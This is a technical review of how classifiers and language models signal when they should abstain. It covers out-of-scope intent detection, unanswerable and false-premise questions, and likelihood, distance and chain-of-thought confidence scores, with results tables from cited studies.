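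With a confidence threshold, BERT, an early pretrained language model, classified 96.2% of supported requests correctly but caught only 52.3% of out-of-scope ones. It missed so many partly because the researchers chose the threshold with the best overall score on a validation set of 3,000 supported requests and only 100 out-of-scope ones. Catching more out-of-scope requests with a stricter threshold could raise that score only slightly.

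Zhang and colleagues created nearer requests for their tests by removing intents from the assistant's list. They removed five of the 15 intents from each of CLINC150's banking and credit-card domains, and 27 of the 77 finely divided intents from BANKING77, a set of 13,083 customer banking queries that *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020) introduced. They then fine-tuned five pretrained models on supported requests alone and set the MSP threshold to maximise the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall, weighting the two equally.

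Recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system declines. Precision is the share of declined requests that were out of scope. In-scope accuracy counts a declined in-scope request as an error. The table gives results for RoBERTa, generally the best of the five models, with five training examples per intent.

| Supported intents | Out-of-scope requests | In-scope accuracy | Recall | Precision |
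|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Near | 83.8 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| Banking | Far | 83.8 | 97.0 | 92.9 |
| Credit cards | Near | 64.5 | 86.8 | 63.3 |
| Credit cards | Far | 81.2 | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| BANKING77 | Near | 43.0 | 83.1 | 46.3 |
| BANKING77 | Far | 62.1 | 93.9 | 68.7 |

The drop in recall for Banking is real, but precision fell mostly because the test set had only 350 near requests, compared with 1,000 far ones. Judging by the figures in both rows, RoBERTa wrongly declined about 75 of the 500 supported requests. With 1,000 near requests, its precision would have been about 91%. On credit cards, in-scope accuracy really did fall, by almost 17 points, because a threshold strict enough to catch 87% of near requests also turned away roughly twice as many supported ones as the threshold for far requests did.

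More training data did not solve the problem. When RoBERTa was trained on all the available examples instead of five per intent, its confidence on near requests went up. It also consistently mistook each unsupported intent for one or two particular supported ones.

Shared keywords, such as "bill" in requests about both due dates and balances, don't fully explain why classifiers confuse similar intents. Zhang and colleagues masked the five words that each of the most confused pairs of intents shared most often, and most of the pairs remained confused. One masked request read "i … to … what day i … to … my water …", and RoBERTa still classified it as a question about the bill's balance, with a confidence of 0.84, even though the remaining words "what day" point to a due date. It classified another masked request, about improving a credit score, as a change of credit limit, with a confidence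 of 0.86. These are single examples, not averages. Because most pairs remained confused without their shared words, a filter for those words wouldn't help much.

### Teaching the classifier where its intents end

Methods that work better change the training. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, gave the classifier an extra class for unknown requests and filled it with artificial outliers. They made the hard ones by mixing the features of two requests with different intents:

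h_outlier = θ h_1 + (1 − θ) h_2, with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1

The easy outliers were sentences from unrelated datasets. With a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, overall accuracy rose from 48.2% for a threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP) to 74.1%. With three quarters known, it rose from 71.9% to 81.1%. The mixed outliers helped much more than the unrelated sentences, as one would expect if the errors come from requests close to the supported intents.

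In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of outlier and combine two sentence encoders. They call plain MSP brittle, but their system still decides with a single threshold on the softmax output. The threshold works better in this system because the network has learned to give some unfamiliar requests low probabilities for every supported intent.

A large language model can reject out-of-scope requests without using a confidence score. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the list of CLINC150 intents and allowed it to reply that a request was out of scope. It caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for a RoBERTa classifier trained on examples of them. It was less accurate than RoBERTa on supported requests, at 89.2% against 96.0%. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) reports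 a similar result. Its classifier, which had an explicit "Out of scope" category, caught 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejected 96 of 4,500 supported ones.

Some of the remaining errors come from mislabeled data. CLINC150 labels a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope, even though weather is one of its intents. More importantly, Rodrigues and Vas used CLINC150's general out-of-scope requests rather than the nearer sets that Zhang and colleagues built, so their result shows that a written option to decline beats a trained extra class on fairly easy cases.

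### Whether larger models separate near requests

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan et al., 2023) tested the LLaMA models, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. It treated half the intents in a CLINC150 domain as known and the other half as outliers. It compared MSP, computed from the probability of the first token of each class name, with cosine distance, which measures how far a request's hidden representation lies from those of known requests.

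| AUROC on near requests | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MSP | 0.720 | 0.739 | 0.733 | 0.823 |
| Banking, cosine distance | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.956 |
| Travel, MSP | 0.584 | 0.639 | 0.650 | 0.739 |
| Travel, cosine distance | 0.887 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.976 |

Scale helped confidence here, mostly at the last increase in model size. But at every size, the hidden representation separated familiar from unfamiliar requests much better than the output probabilities did, so the 65B model had information about unfamiliar intents that MSP did not use.

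Other results show less benefit from size. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a larger classifier narrowed the gap between MSP and perplexity on background shift but left results on semantic shift largely unchanged. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) fine-tuned Llama models on supported requests and scored each new request by its likelihood. On CLINC150, AUROC was 0.821 with 7 billion parameters and 0.820 with 13 billion.

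Scoring text by the fine-tuned model's likelihood divided by that of the original pretrained model helped more, raising AUROC to 0.917 for the smaller model and 0.915 for the larger. The derivation suggests that this works because both models give similar probabilities to ordinary background words, so the ratio largely cancels them and leaves the words that distinguish supported requests from everything else.

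### Reading comprehension and unanswerable questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a BERT model on SQuAD, where the answer to each question is a span of text in a Wikipedia passage. They tested it on mixtures that were half SQuAD and half one of five other datasets, using only answerable questions. They used the probability of the most likely span as the confidence score.

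The score worked well on either half of the mixture alone, but the same score corresponded to different accuracy on each half. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other half. With a single threshold, the model therefore answered too many unfamiliar questions and abstained on too many familiar ones.

To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a calibrator, a separate small model that predicts whether an answer is right from the passage length, the answer length and the five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and one outside dataset, then tested it with a different outside dataset. At 80% accuracy, coverage rose from 48% to 56%, while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 75%. The gains were larger when the two outside datasets were alike. Training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both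 draw on web snippets, improved results on the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A calibrator may still need fresh data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies one fitted on TriviaQA to Natural Questions without refitting it, and cautions that the calibrator has no finite-sample guarantee after such a change.

Averaging over repeated runs also helped. Kamath and colleagues ran the model 30 times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off (dropout), and averaged the probabilities of the chosen answer. Using this average as the confidence score gave 57% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly better than the calibrator without dropout. Using the variation between runs as the score gave only 24%. All these questions had answers, so the experiment concerns correctness, not answerability.

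Kamath and colleagues tested answerability separately, using SQuAD 2.0. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced that dataset, for which crowd workers wrote over 50,000 questions that looked answerable from a passage but were not. Kamath and colleagues' system declined every question on which its confidence fell below a threshold, which they set to maximize its score. It got 53.1% of questions right, or 54.0% with the calibrator, against 48.9% for a trivial baseline that treats every question alike. The same kinds of confidence score had helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but they were almost useless for finding questions with no answer.

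Training on unanswerable questions teaches a model to decline some of them. In *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) fine-tuned a larger BERT model on SQuAD 2.0, and it scored 78.4 on that dataset's unanswerable questions. They then wrote much simpler unanswerable questions about single sentences. One example is the question of when an arrest happened, given only the sentence "He was arrested for his crimes", which contains no time. The model scored 28.5 on questions like this, and 20.8 when the sentence contained a time or place that did not answer the question.

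Training on Multi-NLI before SQuAD 2.0 raised those scores to 75.6 and 46.4, which suggests that the model generalized considerably more broadly than it did with SQuAD 2.0 alone. Multi-NLI has a "neutral" label for statements that a text neither supports nor contradicts, so a model trained on it learns something close to answerability in a different format.

### Four predictions for language models

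These results may not apply to language models, which generate an answer instead of choosing one from a short list. If the causes are the same, four things should follow.

1. Likelihood will miss a false premise that leaves the form and topic of a question unchanged. Replacing "Chemistry" with "Literature" in a question about Marie Curie's Nobel Prize alters one word, and everything else still points to a year that the model associates with her. The news result suggests that some signal may remain, so the prediction is of a weak score, not necessarily one at chance. A large, consistent fall in confidence between answerable questions and their false-premise twins would count against it.

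2. Scale alone will not cure this. Larger models should improve at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and may improve somewhat at answerability too, as LLaMA did with near requests. The prediction fails if the difference between the two disappears as models grow, without any training in when to abstain.

3. Averaging over samples will not help when the error is stable. If a model gives the same unsupported answer a probability of 0.9 on every run, the average is also 0.9. Averaging should still help with answers that change from run to run.

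4. Training on examples of unanswerable questions will transfer mainly to similar ones. A model that learns to decline questions about missing dates should improve less on questions with false premises, unless its training also covers a task that requires checking whether a claim has support.

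## What does the likelihood of a generated answer measure?

The likelihood of an answer measures how predictable its exact words are given the question, not how probable it is that the answer is true. The two often rise and fall together, so thresholds on likelihood catch some errors. But likelihood also depends on how many ways there are to word the answer, how many different answers would be acceptable, and how long the answer is.

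### Three versions of one score

Suppose an answer y to a question x has T tokens, and the model gives the t-th token a probability p_t, based on the question and the tokens before it. Sequence likelihood is the product:

P(y | x) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T

Every factor is at most 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and forty give 0.015. Length-normalised likelihood corrects for this by taking the T-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

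(p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T)^(1/T) = exp((1/T) Σ_t log p_t)

Both of those answers then score 0.9. Perplexity is the reciprocal:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_t)

A threshold on normalised likelihood is equivalent to a threshold on perplexity. For example, releasing answers with a normalised likelihood of at least 0.8 is the same rule as releasing those with a perplexity of at most 1.25.

These formulas concern the likelihood of the answer given the question, P(y | x). The perplexity that separated film reviews from Yelp reviews in the previous section was computed from the likelihood of the input text, p(x). One can be high when the other is low. For example, "Wot is teh capitol of Frnace" is improbable text, but its answer is very predictable. Both likelihoods may be high for the question about Marie Curie's literature prize.

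### How a wrong answer can outscore a right one

Suppose someone asks a model what causes the seasons. The table shows two possible answers with invented probabilities, treating each word as one token.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Likelihood | Length-normalised | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the Sun (wrong) | 0.30, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.288 | 0.73 | 1.36 |
| Tilt of Earth's axis (right) | 0.25, 0.80, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.114 | 0.58 | 1.72 |

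Suppose also that the answer could start with "Earth's" or "Axial", at 0.20 each, and that those versions go on to blame the tilt as well. The right explanation then has a total probability of 0.65, more than twice that of the wrong one. But it is spread over many wordings, and each wording loses probability wherever the sentence could have continued differently. A threshold of 0.70 on normalised likelihood releases the wrong answer and would withhold the right one. A system that always picks the most probable next token would never produce the right one anyway, because "Distance" is the most probable first word. (Semantic entropy tackles this problem by grouping sampled answers that share a meaning.)

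Normalising for length lets predictable words raise an answer's score. If both answers first restate the question in five words, each with a probability of 0.99, their normalised scores rise to 0.87 and 0.78 and both pass the threshold, although the restatement adds no information about the seasons.

The likelihood of an answer also depends on how many other answers are acceptable. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) give two examples from LLaMA-2, an older model. When they asked it to name a president, the most probable first name had a probability of only 0.377, because many other names would also have been right. When they asked about the future of the universe, which physicists have not settled, the model gave a high probability to a single hypothesis. They attribute this to the softmax, which discards the overall size of the logits. A question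 that appeared three times in the training data with three different answers can therefore produce the same probabilities as one that appeared 3,000 times with the same three answers.

These two cases are hand-picked, and probability doesn't always fall when several answers are valid. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin. It answered "heads" ten times out of ten, with a probability of almost 1.0, even when the prompt specified a fair coin. Asked to roll a die, it always answered "4", with an average probability of 0.96 when the prompt did not call the die fair. A token can have a high probability because training made one reply dominant, even when other replies are also valid.

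### A summariser outside its training data

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested perplexity on text that differed from a model's training data to varying degrees in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC news articles and then gave it five other kinds of text. Two were near the training data (articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and the Newsroom collection from 38 publishers), and three were far from it (Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues). Similarity scores based on shared words and phrases supported this division. Unseen BBC articles scored 7.3, the near sets 6.2 and 5.3, and the far sets 2.8 or less.

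The first task was to distinguish these texts from BBC articles. The perplexity of the generated summary did this fairly well for the far sets, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.91, but the AUROC was 0.665 on Newsroom and 0.424 on CNN and the Daily Mail. A value below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed, so the model tended to be more confident in its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than in those of BBC articles. Some of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were useless, including several that consisted only of "All images are copyrighted".

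The alternative that Ren and colleagues proposed measures distance instead of confidence. A summariser has no classes whose centres could serve as reference points, so they averaged the model's hidden states over all the tokens of an article, which gives one vector z per article. They then computed the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors over 10,000 training articles. The Mahalanobis distance of a new article is:

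MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations between the article and the mean. The same calculation works for summaries, using the hidden states from which the model generates them.

Plain distance has a weakness, because a text can be unusual in ways that have nothing to do with leaving the training domain. The relative Mahalanobis distance therefore subtracts the distance from a broad sample of web text, MD_0:

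RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD_0(z)

Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in BBC articles, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 in web text. An article at −3 has a plain distance of 9 and one at 2 has a plain distance of 4, so the first looks more unusual. Relative distance subtracts each article's distance to web text. The first article is equally far from web text, so its relative distance is 9 − 9 = 0, while the second fits web text well and has a relative distance of 4 − 0.25 = 3.75. Relative distance therefore correctly ranks the second as more likely to come from outside the BBC articles.

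If the vectors follow a bell curve, the distance equals minus twice the log density, plus a constant. The difference between two distances therefore ranks texts by the density ratio, which was missing from the image models Li and colleagues tested. Here, general web text stands in for the unknown outliers.

| AUROC for telling texts from BBC news | CNN and Daily Mail (near) | Newsroom (near) | Reddit (far) | Forums (far) | Chat (far) |
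|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis, article | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, article | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis, summary | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Averaging perplexity over ten runs with dropout took ten times as much computation and still reached only 0.497 on CNN and the Daily Mail. As with the LLaMA models and banking requests, the hidden states contained information about unfamiliar inputs that did not show up in the output probabilities.

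### Detecting a strange source and predicting a bad answer

Abstention should depend on the quality of the output rather than the source of the input. Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four sets. The average rating was about 3.5 out of 5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and the Daily Mail, and 1.9 for chat dialogues. A system that declined every article from a publisher other than the BBC would therefore withhold many summaries nearly as good as its usual ones.

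They compared scores with ratings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of summary pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Perplexity was a modest guide to quality on familiar text and nearly useless on the most unfamiliar text. Its correlation with quality was 0.256 on BBC articles, 0.186 on CNN and the Daily Mail, 0.081 on Reddit stories and 0.068 on chat dialogues. With only 100 summaries per set, the last two are hard to distinguish from zero.

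Combining the two scores worked better than either alone. The simplest method converts perplexity and the summary's relative distance to percentile ranks and adds them. Across all four sets, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.300 for perplexity alone to 0.415, and a linear regression on perplexity and both relative distances reached 0.422. Adding ranks helped especially on CNN and the Daily Mail, where the correlation rose from 0.186 to 0.350, but there was no gain on BBC articles.

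Part of the overall improvement comes from telling the sets apart. Relative distance had a correlation of only 0.053 with quality among BBC summaries but 0.385 when all the sets were mixed, because the far sets had both larger distances and worse summaries. A real service that receives such a mixture would benefit similarly, but the benefit would be much smaller if it received only ordinary-looking questions.

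The translation experiments show even more clearly that detecting unfamiliar text differs from predicting output quality. Ren and colleagues trained an English-to-French model and tested it on legal, medical and computing texts, the Koran, film subtitles and Reddit comments, among others. Every detector failed to pick out the legal texts, with no AUROC above 0.511. These texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than held-out sentences from the model's own training source did. The model also translated them better than any other texts, scoring 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality, against 0.674 for the held-out sentences, so not flagging them was the right outcome for abstention.

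Perplexity was also more useful in translation than its detection results suggest. On computing texts, its AUROC for detection was 0.343, worse than guessing, but its correlation with translation quality was 0.225. When the system withheld up to about 65% of translations, the ones it kept were better if it selected them by perplexity alone than by relative distance. Above that rate, relative distance worked better. Perplexity may suit translation better than summarization because the source sentence largely determines what a translation must say, whereas a summary can select different points.

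The near sets in these experiments differ from the training data mostly by background shift. CNN and BBC articles both have correct summaries, so the model is often right to answer. The AUROC of 0.424 shows that perplexity cannot be used to recognise another publisher's news. This result is weaker evidence about semantic shifts, such as a question with no correct answer.

### What a chain of reasoning does to the final tokens

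PEGASUS produced its summary directly. Many newer models first write a long chain of reasoning r and then a short answer a, so the probability of the answer tokens is P(a | x, r), which depends on the chain as well as the question. The probability of the answer given the question alone would average over all the chains the model might have written:

P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) P(a | x, r)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains for some problem end in 42 and 40% end in 36. Once a chain reaches "so the total is", the model mostly copies the next number from the reasoning before it, so suppose it gives that number a probability of 0.99. The probability of 42 given only the question is then about 0.59, but the software uses a single chain and records 0.99 for whichever answer that chain reached.

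*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a reasoning chain. The figures below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, and AUROC measures how well token probability separates right answers from wrong ones.

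| Questions | Chain | Accuracy | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | No | 67.4 | 67.7 | 78.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Yes | 87.9 | 4.9 | 70.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | No | 54.6 | 80.7 | 71.8 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | Yes | 77.4 | 10.6 | 64.2 |

Reasoning made the model much more accurate but its remaining errors harder to identify. Wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities without reasoning, but with it, their probabilities were about as high as those of correct answers. The comparison is imperfect because reasoning corrects the easier mistakes, which leaves a different set of errors to detect. Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model, showed the same pattern when prompted to reason, with AUROC falling from 86.0 to 77.4 on ARC-Challenge.

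Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, reports a similar contrast. In four models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, the probability of the chosen option predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. In reasoning models, the final-answer probabilities were so close to 1 that Kumaran measured them at an earlier point, in some tests by cutting the chain off at 95% of its length. Even then, confidence that the model stated in words predicted correctness better in four of the seven comparisons. (*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) also found stated confidence better calibrated in reasoning models than in others.)

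### Scoring the chain instead of the answer

If the final tokens contain so little information, the score could include the reasoning as well. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three sets of mathematical word problems, using expected calibration error. This is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. An error of zero means that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

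Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model, solved 81.0% of GSMHard, the hardest set. The calibration error of its answer tokens was 0.190, equal to the share of problems it got wrong. A model that gave every answer a probability of 1 would have the same error at this accuracy. The largest gap in any bin was also 0.190, which suggests that nearly all answers, correct or not, fell into the top bin.

Averaging the token probabilities over the whole response reduced the error to 0.144. The whole-response average did better than the answer-only average in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. In Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to an easier set, GSM8K, the running averages for right and wrong solutions started the same and slowly separated as many small differences added up, with no single token revealing the mistake.

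On hard problems this was often not enough. Llama-3.2-3B solved only 25.8% of GSMHard, and its whole-response average still had a calibration error of 0.636. Fitting a curve that converts scores into observed accuracy reduces such errors, often with as few as 50 labelled examples. However, a curve fitted to one model can increase the error of another. When Ma, Schell and colleagues fitted a curve to Qwen3-4B's answer scores on GSM8K and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems, Llama's calibration error rose by 0.458. Such a curve also cannot correct a bad ranking, because a wrong answer that scored higher than a right one never ends up below it.

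Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about whole-chain scores. In *Probability is Not Enough*, they report an average calibration error of 39.3% for length-normalised likelihood across eight models and four sets of competition-style mathematics problems. However, their calibration tests probably used a different mix of right and wrong answers from their accuracy tests. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.1% of one set, so even complete certainty about every answer would give an error of only 23.9%, yet the reported error is 43.6%. The result is good evidence that whole-chain likelihood can be overconfident, but not of how large the error would be in use.

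*Probability is Not Enough* also tested more directly what token probabilities contribute. An earlier method scores confidence by multiplying the probabilities of only those reasoning tokens that seem to matter for the answer. Replacing each of these probabilities with the same constant, so that the score depended only on the number of selected tokens, generally improved calibration. The researchers then built a score that counts the tokens at which two models' next-token predictions differ strongly. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls linearly to 0.05 at ten such tokens. This score had an average calibration error of 13.0%.

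All these problems have answers, so the results concern correctness. The same mechanism should apply to a chain that accepts a false premise in its first line and then reasons to a conclusion, but none of these experiments tested that. One option is to measure confidence before the chain begins. *CALIBER* (2026), a training method, elicits confidence before and after the chain. It treats the early estimate as the chance that the model can solve the question and the late one as the chance that its stated answer is right. The early estimate is closer to a measure of answerability because it doesn't depend on a particular answer, but it should also be low for a difficult question that has a correct answer.

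No version of likelihood has proved best for every task. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, mathematics and programming, and found that their performance depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Larger models also had lower uncertainty scores, so a threshold that suits a small model may be too lenient for a larger one.

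### Whether developers can get the probabilities

Developers cannot compute these scores for some commercial models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message for models in the GPT-5 series, which states that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. However, a user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models return token probabilities when the developer turns reasoning off, unless the developer also requires the output to follow a fixed data format. These are users' accounts of one company's models, and newer models may differ.

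Interfaces that supply probabilities may supply only some of them. Toney-Wails and Wails found in 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. This is usually enough to compute the likelihood of the answer given, but not the exact entropy over all possible tokens. Kumaran obtained probabilities for Gemini 3 Flash through an internal Google interface, but had none for two other reasoning models, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B. Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can compute every score in this section, but those who use a closed reasoning model often have to sample several answers or prompt the model for a confidence estimate.

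## Does confidence fall when a question has no correct answer?

Confidence usually falls only a little, and sometimes not at all. It drops clearly when a question contains a name that points to no particular answer, such as an invented country. It hardly changes when every part of the question is familiar and only the combination is wrong, as is normally the case with a false premise.

### Why an answer to a false premise can be likely

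Consider again the question of when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A model that answers "1911" has gone along with the premise, because a correction would take the form of a sentence about the mistake. The probability of the answer is therefore roughly a product:

P("1911" | question) ≈ P(go along with the premise | question) × P("1911" | question, premise accepted)

Suppose the model accepts the false premise 96% of the time and, when it does, gives 1911 with a probability of 0.92. The overall probability of answering 1911 is then 0.88. For the chemistry prize, the model might accept the premise 99% of the time, which gives 0.91. The 0.92 can be the same for both questions because the name, the prize and the request for a year make 1911 a likely answer in each. The false premise lowers confidence only to the extent that the model was already likely to reject it.

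A model may accept a false premise even when it can state the fact that contradicts it. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, collected facts that Llama-2 models could state when asked directly, changed one detail of each, and wrote questions that assumed the altered fact was true. For example, one question referred to the Nobel Prize in Physics that Einstein won in 1920, but he received the 1921 prize. Llama-2-13B answered all 4,004 direct questions correctly, since only facts it could state were included, but it handled only 24.3% of the false-premise versions correctly.

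The researchers traced part of the failure to particular attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. One head at a time, they substituted the output it produced when the false detail was masked, and measured how this changed the model's recall of the fact. A few heads, mostly in the early layers, had a far larger effect than the rest. Constraining about 1% of the heads raised accuracy by nearly 20%, which is good evidence that the false detail was interfering with a fact the model had stored.

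Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested newer models on false claims, varying how strongly the question presupposed the claim on a scale from 0 to 4. With reasoning turned off, the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B fell from 72.7% at level 0 to 15.5% at level 4. With a medium amount of reasoning, it fell from 78.8% to 29.6%. Qwen 3 8B's accuracy with reasoning fell less, from 80.0% to 55.2%, and the larger Qwen 3 32B scored 52.9% at level 4. These figures measure how often models follow a false premise, but not how confident they are when they do.

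A false statement in the prompt can raise a model's confidence. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. With no other text in the prompt, it answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when it was trained, and the top logit was 30.62, 4.75 above the next. When the prompt also stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model's answer followed this claim, and the top logit was 45.28, 13.24 above the next. If the five tokens listed in the paper for each prompt were the only options, the top token's softmax probability would be 0.984 without the false claim and over 0.99999 with it. For a neutral prompt to think about who had won, it would be 0.87.

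That is a single example, but the main experiment had a similar result. It used 3,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with supporting passages that a language model had rewritten to include plausible errors. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times with and without the passages. On some questions, a model's answers went from mostly right to mostly wrong when it read the false passage. Uncertainty on these questions became more concentrated at low values in all three models, when it should have risen.

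This result calls for caution because the measure covered only the most confident tokens of each response, which may not be the ones that state the wrong fact. High confidence may also be appropriate, since a user who supplies a passage often wants an answer based on it. A false premise in a question is a shorter, less explicit version of such a passage and needs its own test.

### Unanswerable questions that look answerable

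Such a test is informative only if the unanswerable questions resemble the answerable ones. Three datasets attempt this in different ways.

Rajpurkar and colleagues instructed crowd workers to make the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 resemble answerable ones. Each question had to be relevant to a passage, and the passage had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the treaty's name, with the Act as the plausible wrong answer. In a sample of 100 questions written to be unanswerable, 21% replaced a name, number or date with another, 20% used an antonym, and 7% were in fact answerable.

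The best system in 2018 scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD and 66.3 on the new version, while people scored 91.2 and 89.5. When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the planted one. Such errors should be hard to catch with a confidence score, because the passage makes one wrong answer stand out. But SQuAD 2.0 counts a question as unanswerable when the passage doesn't contain the answer, even if the answer exists elsewhere. The 1937 treaty, for example, does have a name, which a model might have learned from another source.

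The questions in the SelfAware dataset come without a passage. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gathered 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. In a sample of 100, half were subjective or philosophical, such as whether someone would rather go into space or explore the deep sea. Others concerned unsettled science, the distant future, or sums with too many unknowns. The researchers then selected 2,337 answerable questions from three existing datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. These were still mostly trivia and reading-comprehension questions, so the two groups differ noticeably in vocabulary.

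*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) avoids this mismatch by taking both groups from one Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. Yu, Min and colleagues labelled about 8,400 of the forum's questions. One person asked how power plants store current, but they do not store it. Another asked why people do not get burned in saunas if water has to be at 100 degrees to become steam.

To label a question, annotators read the most upvoted reply and decided whether it corrected something the question took for granted. Two people judged each question, and a third settled disagreements. Many cases are debatable. For example, a question about how martial artists break cement blocks without breaking their hands counts as presupposing that the blocks are strong. Yu and colleagues note that another group found false presuppositions in only 10% of questions from the same forum, rather than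 about a quarter, because it did not count partial corrections.

### Correct, wrong and unanswerable on one scale

Wagner used SelfAware to compare the two kinds of failure. Five models gave short answers to the same mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, usually 150 of each. For each answer, Wagner recorded the average log-probability of its tokens and the entropy of the first token. He then trained two simple classifiers on these numbers, one to predict whether an answer was correct and the other to predict whether the question was answerable. This is a more generous test of confidence than a plain threshold, because the classifiers can learn how best to combine the two numbers. For comparison, he also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden state at the end of the question.

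| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | AUROC of confidence for correctness | AUROC of confidence for answerability | AUROC of hidden state for answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

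Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in four of the five models. It separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones poorly in all five, and the largest model scored lowest. The samples are small, so individual scores are imprecise. For instance, the 95% interval for Llama's answerability score runs from 0.59 to 0.76.

Even the modest scores for answerability may owe little to the unanswerable questions. The answerable group mixes correct and wrong answers, and its AUROC is a weighted average of the two. If a is the share answered correctly, then:

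AUROC(answerability) = a × AUROC(correct vs unanswerable) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong vs unanswerable)

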